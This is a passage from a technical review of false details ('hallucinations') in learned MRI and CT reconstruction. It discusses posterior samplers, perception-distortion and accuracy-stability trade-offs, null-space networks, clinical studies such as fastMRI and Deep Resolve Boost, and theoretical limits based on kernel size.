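Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, examined such errors by using a finite set of training images as the prior. This let them compute the missing term without the shortcut and compare the two versions at each step. Diffusion posterior sampling gave the measurements too much or too little weight during sampling, depending on one setting. The final image could then contain content that was common in training but ruled out by the recording, or content that fitted the recording but was ruled out by the prior. Another family of methods,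 which approximates the candidates with a bell-shaped distribution, tended to settle on one type of image too early and also gave some possibilities the wrong probability. A prior with distinct clusters of likely images was enough to cause such failures, even without a complicated instrument or several competing answers.

The 9% rates in the lesion example therefore assume an ideal sampler. A sampler that drew the lesion in 30% of patients instead of 10% would insert it falsely in 27% of patients and miss it in 7%. If it drew the lesion in only 2%, it would insert it falsely in 1.8% and miss it in 9.8%. Differences between repeated draws can be a warning sign, but the draws may vary too much or too little if the sampler's probabilities are wrong.

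According to Zach and colleagues, the usual image-quality scores cannot reveal such errors. They built a benchmark from artificial signals whose posterior they could sample accurately with another method, so researchers can check a diffusion sampler's draws directly. They also describe avoiding the shortcut by giving the network the measurements during training. Such a network typically performs worse when the scanner settings change, because it learned the settings along with the images.

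### The price of realism

Blau and Michaeli turned the tension between accuracy and realism into a theorem. They call the average difference between outputs and true images distortion. They measure perceptual quality by how closely the outputs as a group match real images as a group. One such measure is the best possible success rate at telling the two apart:

success rate = ½ + ½ d,

where d, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

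In the lesion example, a pixel value of 0.1 never occurs in a real image, so an observer can always identify the averaged output. If the artificial outputs never show the lesion, the observer can be certain that an image is real only when it shows one, and guessing "artificial" in all other cases gives a success rate of 55%. For posterior samples, the rate is 50%, the same as chance.

This test applies to a group of images, so a method can score perfectly and still be wrong about individual patients. A system could pass by ignoring each scan and returning a random real image from another patient.

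The theorem holds for every measure of distortion. As the permitted distortion rises, the best achievable realism improves or stays the same. For the usual measures of realism, the curve is also convex, so when either distortion or realism is near its best, improving it slightly makes the other much worse. In the lesion example, moving from the average to the likeliest value raises the error only from 0.09 to 0.10 and lowers the observer's success rate from 100% to 55%. Lowering that rate by the last five percentage points, to 50%, raises the error to 0.18.

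Blau and Michaeli also proved that perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum squared error. A posterior sample and the true object are like two independent draws from the same distribution, and the expected squared difference between two such draws is twice the variance. In the lesion example, no method can achieve perfect realism with less error than this, because the scan contains no information about which patients have the lesion. In other problems, perfect realism can be achieved with less error.

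Blau and Michaeli tested the theory on 16 algorithms for enlarging photographs fourfold. No algorithm had both the lowest error and the best realism under any of the six error measures they used. The most realistic algorithms had a root-mean-square error nearly 1.4 times that of the most accurate, or nearly double the squared error. Researchers later extended the idea to image compression, where the amount of stored data is a third quantity in the trade-off, as *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) explains.

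### Doubling the uncertainty

Cohen and colleagues proved a related result about uncertainty. They measure it by entropy power, which describes how widely a quantity's possible values spread:

N(X | Y) = (1 / 2πe) exp(2h(X | Y) / d).

Here h(X | Y) is the entropy of the true image X given the recording Y, and d is the number of values in the image. For a single value with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, entropy power equals the variance. Cohen and colleagues call N(X | Y) the inherent uncertainty of the problem, because no method can recover the information the measurement lost.

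The error of a perfectly realistic method provably has at least twice the inherent uncertainty, measured as N(X | Y), the entropy power of the truth X given the recording Y. The factor of two follows from the entropy power inequality. Given the recording, the truth and the output are independent and each has entropy power N(X | Y), so their difference has entropy power of at least 2N(X | Y). For example, if a pixel's posterior is Gaussian with a variance of 100, the error of the posterior average has an entropy power of 100, and the error of a posterior sample has an entropy power of 200.

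The result depends on a strict definition of realism, in which the distribution of outputs for each recording must match the posterior. Blau and Michaeli use a looser definition that compares outputs with real images over all recordings together. A method can meet the looser definition without sampling the posterior, and the doubling need not apply to it. For methods that fall short of perfect realism, Cohen and colleagues give a formula in which the factor rises from 1 to 2. They derive it only for the Rényi divergence, one measure of the distance between distributions, and conjecture that other measures behave similarly.

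Entropy power also doesn't count false details, because it measures the spread of the error, whether the error is an invented lesion or slightly wrong texture everywhere. The theorem gives no useful bound for the lesion example, because a pixel with only two possible values has an entropy power of zero, and doubling it still gives zero. The doubling from 0.09 to 0.18 is a result about squared error.

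Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on fourfold enlargement of photographs and on filling in missing regions, using three automatic scores of visual quality. No method achieved both high quality and low uncertainty, and among the best methods, small gains in quality came with large increases in uncertainty. In the images they show, invented details also become more common as visual quality rises. This evidence is weaker than the theorem. Entropy is very hard to estimate for whole images, so the researchers plotted an upper bound on it, which can rise even if the uncertainty itself does not. Both trade-offs concern what a method gives up to produce realistic outputs, while Iagaru and colleagues study limits that apply to every method.

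### When the training cases differ from the patient

All these calculations assume that the prior is right. A learned prior reflects the mix of cases in the training data, which may differ from the mix in a clinic. Suppose half the training patients had the invisible lesion, perhaps because researchers wanted enough examples of it, but only 10% of clinic patients have it. With the same scanner and recordings, the averaging network now shows a ghost of strength 0.5 in everyone, and its error rises from 0.09 to 0.25. The sampler inserts a false lesion in 45% of clinic patients and misses a real one in 5%. If only 1% of the training patients had the lesion, the sampler would insert a false one in 0.9% of clinic patients and miss a real one in 9.9%.

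Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, showed how strong this effect can be. They trained networks to convert brain MRI images from one type, FLAIR, to another, T1. They used 1,700 synthetic slices, half with tumours, and kept 300 for testing. They varied the share of tumour slices among the T1 training images from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points and trained three kinds of network at each step, 33 networks in all.

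CycleGAN, which learns from unpaired images, was the most affected. One network converts FLAIR to T1 and a second converts the result back. Training rewards T1 outputs that resemble the T1 collection and reconstructions that match the original. The FLAIR training images always contained equal numbers of healthy and tumour slices. CycleGAN removed tumours from the images it converted when the T1 collection had none, and added tumours to healthy brains when every T1 image had one. Converting the result back did not prevent this, because an image can look different from the original and still contain the information needed to rebuild it.

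A GAN trained on matching pairs gave more stable results, but its pixel errors still changed with the training mix. In some of its images, the tumour appeared larger as the share of tumours in training increased. The third kind of network had no discriminator and minimised the absolute error of each pixel. It was the most consistent, failing clearly only when it was trained only on tumour-free slices and then given one with a tumour. A network trained only on tumour slices could still convert healthy ones, probably because every tumour slice also contains healthy tissue.

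A classifier with 80% accuracy, rather than a doctor, judged whether converted images contained a tumour, so the exact rates are uncertain. The training mixes were also deliberately extreme, and the researchers call their main illustration a caricature. But these tumours, unlike the invisible lesion, were in the input images. A system trained to match its training collection can therefore contradict the evidence in its input as well as fill gaps in it.

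### Letting the network change only the null space

One remedy stops a network from altering anything that the instrument measured. The idea appears in *Deep Null Space Learning for Inverse Problems* (2018). A conventional method first produces an image x that fits the data. A network U then proposes a correction, and the system keeps only the part of it that lies in the null space:

f(x) = x + (I - A⁺A) U(x).

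For example, if the recorded pair averages are (5, 5), the first image could be (5, 5, 5, 5). If the network then outputs the change (4, -2, 1, 1), the system subtracts each pair's average from it and adds only (3, -3, 0, 0). The result, (8, 2, 5, 5), still fits the recording because its pair averages are still (5, 5).

*Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems* (Haltmeier and Hwang, 2026) compared such a network with an unrestricted one in a small simulation. The training images each showed a striped square, and the second test set had plain grey squares instead. Both networks started from the same conventional reconstruction. The table gives the average peak signal-to-noise ratio over 20 images, in decibels. Higher is better, and an increase of 3 means half the squared error.

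| Method | Striped squares, as in training | Grey squares, unlike training |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional reconstruction | 15.5 | 23.7 |
| Unrestricted network | 19.2 | 19.8 |
| Null-space network | 15.9 | 27.3 |

On the unfamiliar squares, the unrestricted network made the conventional image worse, while the null-space network improved it. But the restriction also limited the null-space network on familiar squares, where it barely improved on its starting point. The results were less clear on a second score, structural similarity, where the unrestricted network came out slightly ahead even on the grey squares. The test used only a few simple images, so it illustrates the idea but does not establish how well it works in a scanner.

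There is also a mathematical guarantee that, as the noise shrinks to zero, the output approaches the true object, provided the network would produce that object from perfect data. If the network always fills the gap with healthy tissue, the guarantee does not cover a patient with a lesion that the measurements cannot detect. Haltmeier and Hwang accept that some hallucinations that fit the data are unavoidable, and add that a correction which properly removes an artefact in one class of images may look like a hallucination in another.

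The network cannot repair the measured part either. Frikel, Göppel and Haltmeier (2023), in *Data-proximal null-space networks for inverse problems*, point out that any noise there stays in the image. They also cite work showing that data consistency does not control how sensitive what the network fills in is to small changes in the input.

In idealised theory, any change to an object of limited size affects a CT scan taken from a limited range of angles, but many changes have only an extremely faint effect. A strict null-space network would therefore have nothing to adjust, even though much of the image is practically unmeasured. Frikel and colleagues instead let the network alter the predicted recording by up to a fixed amount, β. In their CT experiments, this looser version did substantially better than the strict one.

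Even a small β can permit a large change in the image. For the instrument that records the difference within a pair at one hundredth of its size, a β of 0.05 lets the network change that difference by up to 5. Only the strict version, not the looser one, guarantees that edges the scan reliably captures stay in place.

### Steadying the prior's steps

Jin and colleagues try to correct how the model fills in unmeasured content. At each step of diffusion posterior sampling, the diffusion model changes the image, and a measurement step then adjusts the result to match the recording more closely. This adjustment is weak or absent for content that hardly affects the recording, so a false detail added by the model can remain.

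The Robust Prior Update method tests each proposed change before using it. It moves the current image a short distance in the opposite direction to the proposed change and runs the diffusion model again from there to get a new proposal. It then applies the new change to the image as it was before the move. This is meant to make the change more cautious and less dependent on the exact starting point. The rule for the measurement step stays the same.

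The researchers tried the method on 1,000 photographs of faces, each with a square hole covering about a quarter of the picture. The signal-to-noise ratio rose from 19.7 to 20.4 decibels. Three people also compared each result with that of the original sampler, without seeing the true photograph. A majority preferred the new method for 68 images and the original sampler for 6. The paper's headline preference rate of 91.9% comes from these 74 images and leaves out the other 926, for which there was no majority. When the three people could see the true photograph, a majority preferred the new method for 102 images and the original sampler for 10.

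The advantage was smaller for blurred faces. For one kind of blur, when readers could see the true photograph, they preferred the new method for 25 images and the old one for 4. Without the true photograph, they preferred the new method for 7 and the old one for 6. On a broader collection of photographs, the preferences were too few and too evenly divided to show a clear benefit.

Realism, measured by how closely the outputs as a group resembled real photographs, got worse in every test. Jin and colleagues note that the new images can look slightly smoother. The perception-distortion trade-off would predict both lower error and less realism for a more cautious method, so part of the gain may come from trading realism for lower error.

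The researchers tested the method only on photographs and with one sampler. It does not flag the false details that remain, and it adds no information about what the instrument missed. If greater caution made a sampler draw the invisible lesion in 5% of patients instead of 10%, false lesions would fall from 9% to 4.5% of patients, and missed ones would rise from 9% to 9.5%.

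## How often do false details appear in hospital scans?

Nobody has measured a general rate of hallucination in hospital scans. Researchers have counted artefacts, published individual examples of false or missing lesions, and tested whether radiologists do as well with learned reconstructions as with conventional ones. New artefacts can be very common in accelerated scans even when radiologists judge the images to be as good as before.

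### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

In 2020, researchers at Facebook and New York University held a competition in reconstructing shortened brain scans, described in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020). The organisers took complete scans, deleted most of the data, and asked teams to reconstruct the images from the rest. Teams had 6,405 scans for developing their methods, and the organisers used another 894 for judging.

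One track used fourfold acceleration and another eightfold, both with data from Siemens scanners, like the training data. A third track used fourfold acceleration with data from GE and Philips scanners, which were not represented in the training data.

Eight groups submitted 19 entries. The organisers picked three finalists in each track by structural similarity to the complete scans. Six radiologists then looked at six cases per track, with the complete scans beside them, and ranked the finalists on how well they showed disease. They found false features in all three tracks:

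| Track | Finalist | Its average structural similarity | False feature in one of its images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | Neurospin | 0.959 | a blood vessel |
| Eightfold | ATB | 0.944 | a bright line resembling a cleft filled with fluid |
| Fourfold, other scanners | ResoNNance | 0.913 | a groove in the brain's surface, or a prominent vessel |

The network may have created the false vessel by turning a distortion around surgical staples into normal-looking anatomy. In other images, a network made an abnormality look more like a normal groove or vessel.

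In 16 of the 18 cases, the radiologists' favourite was also the finalist with the highest structural similarity. This score is still poor at detecting small false details because it is an average over the whole image. If a false vessel lowered the local score from 0.96 to zero over 300 of the 102,400 pixels in a 320 × 320 image, the average would fall by only 0.003.

At fourfold acceleration, several radiologists thought the finalists showed disease about equally well. In the other two tracks, several said none of the images would be acceptable. The previous year's challenge, on knees, had similar results, with every eightfold entry starting to miss disease.

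These results show that hallucinations can occur in the best entries, but not how often. Muckley and colleagues showed examples without counting them, and they knew of no automatic way to do so. A neuroradiologist chose the 18 cases to cover a wide range of conditions, so they don't represent typical patients. The methods are also six years old, and eightfold acceleration is beyond what most hospitals use.

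### Deep Resolve Boost in brain scans

Better evidence about hospital practice comes from Deep Resolve Boost, a product that Siemens Healthineers sells for its MRI scanners. In *Deep Resolve*, Behl, one of the company's marketing managers, presents it as a way to deal with the image noise that comes with faster scanning.

Hakim, Rohner and colleagues compared accelerated brain scans that used the product with standard scans. Their paper, *Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for Neuroradiology*, appeared in the American Journal of Neuroradiology, online in 2025 and in print in 2026. Iagaru and colleagues quote its main results. A sequence here means one of the series of images in an MRI examination.

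| Finding for the accelerated scans | Share |
|---|---|
| Good or fair image quality | 94.5% of cases |
| Quality equal to or better than the standard scan | 95.7% of sequences |
| Artefacts more pronounced | 27.3% of sequences |
| New artefacts | 84.8% of sequences |

The quoted summary doesn't give the number of patients or readers, so we can't tell how precise these percentages are. If the second and fourth rows refer to the same sequences, at least 80% of sequences had a new artefact but no loss of overall quality (84.8 + 95.7 - 100 = 80.5).

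Image quality was worse in some brain regions than the overall scores suggest. The accelerated scans showed the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum less clearly, and the artefacts commonly affected the brainstem and deep grey matter. In two patients, the temporal lobes showed new signals that a radiologist might have mistaken for disease. Hakim and colleagues checked the other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, and found no lesions there.

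Iagaru and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that hallucinations in MRI "are not rare events", but the figures don't support a conclusion that strong. The two temporal lobe cases are close to what most people mean by a hallucination, but the 84.8% covers every kind of new artefact, including kinds that nobody would mistake for anatomy or disease.

### When a new artefact is not a hallucination

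An artefact is any feature of an image that does not correspond to the patient's anatomy. Many artefacts in accelerated scans are not hallucinations, because they look implausible or come from the measurements.

Some false details are easy to recognise. *Feasibility of deep learning-accelerated ultrafast T1-weighted VIBE Dixon imaging of the pelvis* (2026) describes parallel stripes, which appear where the signal is weak, and aliasing, in which part of the body shows up in the wrong place. A radiologist who knows these patterns is unlikely to report them as disease.

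Learned reconstruction also makes some existing artefacts easier to see. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* (2025) compared Deep Resolve with conventional imaging in 26 patients. It suggests that the extra sharpness of the learned images exaggerates the edges of these artefacts as well as the edges of tissue.

The way a scanner collects data can also create false features. *The Current Status of AI-accelerated MRI Techniques in Clinical Use* (Haller, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) shows an accelerated scan of a lower back with an uneven signal inside the spinal canal that could be mistaken for a tumour. A standard scan several days later was normal. The paper suggests that the shortened scan may have changed how moving spinal fluid appeared, or left the fluid less time to recover its signal between pulses. In either case, the network could have reproduced its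 data faithfully. The patient might still have been alarmed unnecessarily, but the remedy would be to change the scan settings, not the network.

Conventional scans have artefacts too. They take longer, so the patient has more time to move. In *Deep Learning HASTE for Upper Abdominal MRI*, 166 patients had both a conventional scan and a fast scan with learned reconstruction. Three readers found fewer artefacts in the fast scans, whereas the pelvic study found slightly more. Readers can also disagree about the same images. In *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2\*-Weighted Images* (2025), three readers compared two learned methods. One found significantly more artefacts with the newer method, and the other two found no significant difference.

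An artefact count can also underestimate hallucination, because readers mark only what looks wrong and can miss a convincing false groove. If a network replaces a lesion with what looks like healthy tissue, readers may see nothing to mark.

### From artefacts to wrong diagnoses

A new artefact can cause a false diagnosis only if it resembles disease and the radiologist accepts it despite the patient's other images. Hakim and colleagues' percentages, as quoted, describe only how often new artefacts appear.

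Suppose 85% of sequences contain a new artefact. If one in 50 of these artefacts resembles a lesion, and comparison with the other images rules out nine in ten of those, a false finding remains in 0.17% of sequences. If one in five resembles a lesion and comparison rules out only half, the figure is 8.5%. These fractions are invented, but they show that the same artefact rate can lead to false-finding rates that differ by a factor of 50. Neither figure includes missed lesions, which need to be counted separately.

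*Effects of deep learning based reconstruction*, a study of neck scans, found that readers were more confident in detecting lesions with learned reconstruction, even though artefacts lying over the anatomy were slightly worse, with an average score of 3.78 against 3.95 for conventional images. A sharp false lesion would also raise readers' confidence, so the increase does not show that they detected lesions more accurately.

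### Do radiologists reach the same diagnosis?

An interchangeability study tests this more directly. Radiologists sometimes disagree even when they read identical images, so the researchers first measure that disagreement. They then measure how much it grows when one radiologist reads the new kind of image and the other reads the standard kind. If agreement falls from 85% to 84%, for example, disagreement has grown by one percentage point. The researchers set the largest acceptable increase in advance.

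Muckley and colleagues cite a study of this kind in which fourfold-accelerated knee scans passed. That study used the network that the 2020 challenge gave contestants as a baseline. NYU later began a larger test across several hospitals and scanner manufacturers. In *AI reconstruction to prove true disrupter to MRI practice*, the radiology news site AuntMinnie reports that radiologists around the country read the same cases in both versions to see whether they reach the same diagnosis.

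Some studies have found that learned reconstruction improves detection. Altmann and colleagues scanned 211 patients with suspected stroke using both a conventional protocol of about 14 minutes and an accelerated one of about three. AuntMinnie's *Deep-learning accelerated brain MRI improves stroke lesion detection* reports that they detected fresh stroke damage better on the accelerated scans. A faster scan can plausibly help because it gives an ill patient less time to move.

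Other comparisons are reassuring but provide weaker evidence. The 26-patient study found no clear case in which the learned method hid disease. *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences* (2026) compared learned and conventional images of the eye sockets in 25 patients. Two neuroradiologists, who did not know which method had produced each image, were about equally confident in detecting lesions with either. The learned images had sharper edges, but the more experienced reader preferred the conventional ones for detail inside the tissue.

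Accelerated scans can miss small lesions. Haller and colleagues describe a study of 33 patients with 94 brain metastases, five of which went undetected on the accelerated images. Metastases under 4 millimetres that took up little contrast agent were the most likely to be missed. The scan settings were unusual, so better settings might have shown more of them. Missing one tiny tumour may not matter much if a patient already has several larger ones, but it could change treatment for a patient with no other known metastases.

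Haller and colleagues also show scans of a patient whose probable tiny metastases were visible on a standard scan, absent from a later scan that used a commercial learned method, and visible again on the next standard scan. They took care to rule out differences in slice position and angle. In another patient, about fivefold acceleration cut one sequence from 3 minutes 38 seconds to 45 seconds, and several small white matter abnormalities became harder to see.

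Errors can also affect the volumes of brain structures, which hospitals measure with MRI. Bash, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Enables 60% Accelerated Volumetric Brain MRI While Preserving Quantitative Performance*, found that these measurements were well preserved overall. But in a study of multiple sclerosis cited by Haller and colleagues, learned acceleration lowered the measured volume of the whole brain by 0.9% and raised that of the thalamus by 4%. Brains shrink by about 1% a year in healthy controls and 3% in people with Alzheimer's disease, so a patient scanned with one method and then the other could appear to have gained or lost a year's worth of tissue.

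### What reader trials can miss

Haller and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are probably rare at the twofold to fourfold acceleration typical of hospitals. This is an expert judgment, not a measured rate, and they say researchers still need to work out how to test it. They also state that nobody has reported such problems with commercial tools used as recommended. Their example of the vanishing metastases involved a commercial tool, but they don't say whether the hospital followed the recommended settings.

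Their review covers 93 studies and about 12,000 patients. Nearly all the studies assessed how good the images looked, but only 27 clearly included a dedicated analysis of small lesions. Of the 82 studies of tools from scanner makers, 18 (22%) did. The reviewers asked the vendors to supply the studies, so unfavourable ones may be missing. One reviewer has stock or options in Subtle Medical, which sells such a tool. An employee of the company also co-authored *Comparison of Deep-Learning-Based Reconstruction of Knee MRI with Conventional Sequences* (Husain, Belmustakov and colleagues, 2026), a recent study of its software. These ties are a reason to want independent trials, though they don't make the findings wrong.

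Small trials cannot rule out rare errors. If a method hid disease in 11% of patients, a study of 26 patients would have about a 5% chance of including no such cases. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 patients with no cases. Larger trials can also miss rare errors if they report only average agreement. Hallucinations that change the diagnosis of one patient in 200 lower agreement by at most half a percentage point, and a trial of 100 patients has only a 39% chance of including such a patient.

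Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, had three readers examine two sets of images, produced by applying two learned methods to the same scans from 47 patients. Comparing the two sets would not expose a mistake that both methods share. If readers see only the reconstructed image, they have even less chance of noticing a plausible error. Studies in which readers find more lesions also need an independent check that the extra lesions are real.

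Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, raise the more basic objection that a reader trial tests a chosen task, such as finding faint liver lesions, while hallucinations vary and often appear where nobody thought to look. The researchers, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration, therefore compared whole CT images with their originals, patch by patch.

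In one study, researchers reduced the resolution of 188 CT images from one patient fourfold, then restored them with a generative adversarial network trained on smooth-looking images of six other patients. An automatic test flagged 3.7% of patches (about two per image) as possible hallucinations when the patient's images were also smooth, and 6.5% (about four per image) when they were sharper than the training images.

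A distribution shift may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. A second network, trained on sharp images, also had more flagged patches on the sharp set (7.5%) than on the smooth one (4.2%). Sharp images may be harder to restore.

These percentages don't measure how often false details appear in hospital scans either, because they come from one patient and two experimental networks. They also depend on a threshold that the researchers set using examples from the same patient. A stricter threshold would flag more patches, including more false alarms. An expert would still need to check the flagged patches, and many might not affect a diagnosis.

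Most patients have no second image for such comparisons because the accelerated sequence typically replaces the standard one, as Haller and colleagues note. Some staff at the hospital behind the 26-patient study prefer to mix conventional and learned sequences because they worry that collecting less data and reconstructing the rest could hide disease. Without a standard version, radiologists can still look for a suspicious feature on neighbouring slices and other types of image, as Hakim and colleagues did for the false signals in the temporal lobes. That check works less well for a lesion missing from the image, because nothing there prompts the radiologist to look for it.

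## Can a better model avoid hallucination?

A larger network trained on more scans can learn a more accurate prior, but it still receives the same input for any two objects that produce the same recording. A big enough network can provably approximate practically any rule for turning recordings into images. Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues (2025) point out in *Average Kernel Sizes* that this flexibility does not solve the problem, because no rule that gives one answer per recording can be right about both objects.

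### Two signals with almost the same recording

Similar difficulties arise when two recordings are nearly the same. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) proved several results about this case, and most of them apply to any reconstruction method, learned or not. "Kernel" is another name for the null space. The final version appeared in SIAM Review in 2025.

An instrument records the average of each pair in a four-number signal, along with the difference within the first pair at one hundredth of its size. The signals (5, 5, 5, 5) and (9, 1, 5, 5) have the same pair averages, but their scaled differences are 0 and 0.08. The distance between the signals, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries, is 5.7. A method that gets both signals right must therefore magnify the 0.08 change in the recording about 71-fold.

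The noise on the faint reading is about 0.05, so a method this sensitive will often confuse the two signals. If the noise follows a bell curve and the method returns whichever signal fits the faint reading better, its output will show a false difference in 21% of recordings of the flat signal and miss the real difference in 21% of recordings of the other.

The general result covers any continuous method that recovers two objects x and x′ to within η, where their noise-free recordings also differ by no more than η. Near the recording of x, the method must magnify some changes by at least

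(‖x - x′‖ - 2η) / η.

With η = 0.08, this gives 69 for the two signals, slightly less than 71 because the formula allows for small errors in the outputs. The more accurately a method recovers both signals, the more unstable it has to be.

A stable method can avoid this. If it never magnifies a change in the recording more than twofold, its outputs for the two noise-free recordings differ by at most 0.16, so it gives practically the same answer for both signals. If that answer is (9, 1, 5, 5), the method produces a false positive when the signal is flat, and if it is flat, the method produces a false negative when the difference is real. A compromise of (7, 3, 5, 5) is wrong by 2.8 in both cases.

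Gottschling and colleagues call this the accuracy-stability trade-off. They illustrate it with three networks trained on the same images, using about 17% of the frequency data, with measurements that were noise-free, slightly noisy or very noisy. The network trained on noise-free measurements was the most accurate on clean data but the least stable when the researchers added the most damaging noise they could find, while the network trained on very noisy measurements was the most stable and the least accurate. Adding noise during training is an easy way to exchange accuracy for stability, but it does not remove the trade-off.

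The paper also states that hallucinations of this kind "are not rare events", a stronger claim than its theorem supports. If the noise can take any value, the theorem guarantees only that the probability of a hallucination is above zero. When the noise on the faint reading falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the 21% error rate in the example falls to 0.003%, and the theorem covers both cases. It also shows that some bell-shaped noise with a small average offset causes hallucinations almost every time, but a real scanner may not have that noise. A more worrying result in practice is that, in one of the paper's tests, random noise with no offset made an MRI network remove a real feature from an image, and the result looked realistic.

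### Details that move from one image to another

Stable methods can hallucinate for a simpler reason. Suppose a method magnifies changes by at most L, and it recovers an image x with an added detail x_det to within δ. Suppose also that the detail contributes no more than δ to the recording. If the method then receives a recording of x without the detail, with noise of up to δ, its output is

x + x_det + z, with ‖z‖ ≤ (1 + 2L)δ.

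In the four-value example, let L be 2 and δ be 0.08. If a method correctly recovers (9, 1, 5, 5), its output for a recording of the flat signal will be within 0.4 of (9, 1, 5, 5), so it will have transferred a detail from one signal to another.

Gottschling and colleagues demonstrated detail transfer by training a network to recover a brain image with a thumb and a Mickey Mouse figure added. The simulated scan kept a fifth of the frequency data. They had designed the Mickey Mouse figure to lie in the null space, while the thumb clearly affected the measurements. When they gave the network a scan of the same brain without the additions, it inserted Mickey Mouse but not the thumb. In a similar CT experiment, with data from 50 angles, a network inserted the word "SIAM" into a clean image.

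These researchers planted the details, so the experiments show the mechanism but do not measure how often it occurs. A small tumour in the training images could have the same effect if it barely changes the measurements. The network might then add the tumour to images of healthy patients. A network trained on healthy tissue might instead leave a tumour out of the image of a patient who has one.

Good test scores cannot rule out hallucination. A stable method may perform well on a finite set of images, even one that includes both the training and test images. Gottschling and colleagues proved that any such set belongs to infinitely many larger collections on which the method hallucinates for every image outside the original set. In their proof, the extra images are copies of a known image with a nearly invisible detail added, and the method fails by leaving the detail out. The proof gives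 no reason to think that images of real patients resemble these constructed ones.

The same theorem also shows that an algorithm exists that gets every image in the collection right if the full collection is known in advance. It relies on the tiny trace that each added detail leaves in a noise-free recording, so noise larger than that trace would make it fail.

### How wrong must a method be?

Iagaru and colleagues build on this work to put limits on the size of a hallucination. They start with a set M₁ of objects that count as realistic. Let f(x) be the noise-free recording of an object x, and let ε be the largest possible noise. For a recording y, the feasible set is

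F_y = {x in M₁ : ‖f(x) - y‖ < ε}.

Its diameter, diam(F_y), is the greatest distance between any two objects in it. The worst-case kernel size, K, is the largest diameter for any possible recording:

K = sup_y diam(F_y).

Here "sup" means the largest diameter, or the value the diameters approach if there is no largest. The definitions also work for nonlinear instruments.

If the four-value instrument records only the pair averages (5, 5), and any values from 0 to 10 are realistic, the two signals furthest apart are (10, 0, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 0, 10). They differ by 10 in every position, so the diameter is √400 = 20. No two signals with values from 0 to 10 can be further apart, so K is also 20.

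The basic limit comes from an earlier paper by Gottschling and others. For every method φ, the largest error over all realistic objects and possible noise is at least half the kernel size:

½K ≤ sup ‖x - φ(y)‖.

The proof uses only the triangle inequality. If two objects share a recording and lie a distance D apart, a single answer cannot be closer than D/2 to both. Any single answer to (5, 5) can therefore be wrong by at least 10. The flat answer (5, 5, 5, 5) achieves this minimum because it is never wrong by more than 5 in any position. The more detailed answer (9, 1, 5, 5) does worse, since it is 14.6 from (0, 10, 10, 0).

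Training may not find the answer with the smallest worst error. If the only training signal with this recording is (9, 1, 5, 5), training pushes the network to return exactly that signal. Gottschling and colleagues proved more generally that for some collections of objects, a stable method with very small errors on its training and test images cannot also achieve the smallest possible worst error.

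### Detail transfer as a definition of hallucination

The half-kernel limit applies to every kind of error, including blur. To separate out hallucinations, Iagaru and colleagues define them through detail transfer. A method hallucinates a detail x_det of size η on the true object x if all of the following hold:

- x + x_det is itself realistic.
- For a chosen set of noise values, the output is within η of x + x_det and at least η from x.
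- For at least one of those noise values, the method returns x + x_det exactly.

If the truth x is (6, 4, 1, 9) and the method returns (9, 1, 5, 5), the false detail x_det is (3, -3, 4, -4). The output equals x + x_det and lies 7.1 from the truth, so the method has hallucinated at every size up to 7.1. The definition also covers removing details, since x_det can cancel something that is really there.

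The main results concern consistent methods, whose outputs always pass the data consistency check. They also assume that the outputs are realistic. Such a method can hallucinate only details that are nearly invisible in the data:

‖f(x + x_det) - f(x)‖ ≤ 2ε.

The true object's noise-free recording is within ε of the actual recording. If an output passes the consistency check, its noise-free recording is also within ε of the actual recording, so the two noise-free recordings can differ by at most 2ε. A method that adds a detail that changes the noise-free recording by more than this has failed the check.

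The detail cannot be larger than the kernel size either. The truth and the output both belong to the feasible set for the same recording, so

‖x_det‖ ≤ diam(F_y) ≤ K.

The last result shows that some hallucination is inevitable. For any η below half the diameter of F_y, a consistent method whose outputs all lie within η of one another hallucinates at size η on some realistic object in F_y. A method that returns one image always meets this condition. Its answer is at least half the diameter from some other member of F_y, and that member could be the true object.

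Iagaru and colleagues describe this result as the inevitable transfer of small details, but "small" means anything up to half the diameter. For the recording (5, 5), η can be as close to 10 as one likes, and the false detail can be larger. If the truth is (0, 10, 10, 0), the answer (9, 1, 5, 5) is wrong by 9 in each of the first two positions.

A second version of the result applies to methods that are too stable, whether or not they are consistent. If the output stays within η of one image for any noise in the recording, the method must again hallucinate on some object. Iagaru and colleagues conclude that adding noise to the training data, which makes a network more stable, does not protect against hallucination.

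### Blurred digits with and without noise

Iagaru and colleagues tested the link between ambiguity and hallucination on images of handwritten digits. They blurred each 28 × 28 image and reduced it to 12 × 12, then trained three networks of the same design to restore the original. They trained one network without noise and the other two with noise levels of 0.3 and 0.6, measured as the overall size of the noise across the small image. The training images included no 1s, 3s or 4s. They then examined each network's restorations of the first 100 test images.

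The network trained without noise produced no hallucinations and restored almost every image perfectly, including the digits absent from its training data. The network trained at a noise level of 0.3 produced some hallucinations, and the one trained at 0.6 produced more and worse ones. All the outputs from these two networks were consistent with their inputs, so a data consistency check would not have caught the false digits.

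The first network succeeded, even though reducing 784 pixel values to 144 leaves at least 640 null-space directions, because no two images in the collection had exactly the same small version. Without noise, every feasible set contained one image and the kernel size was zero. The closest small versions were 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so noise of 0.3 or 0.6 could make some of them indistinguishable.

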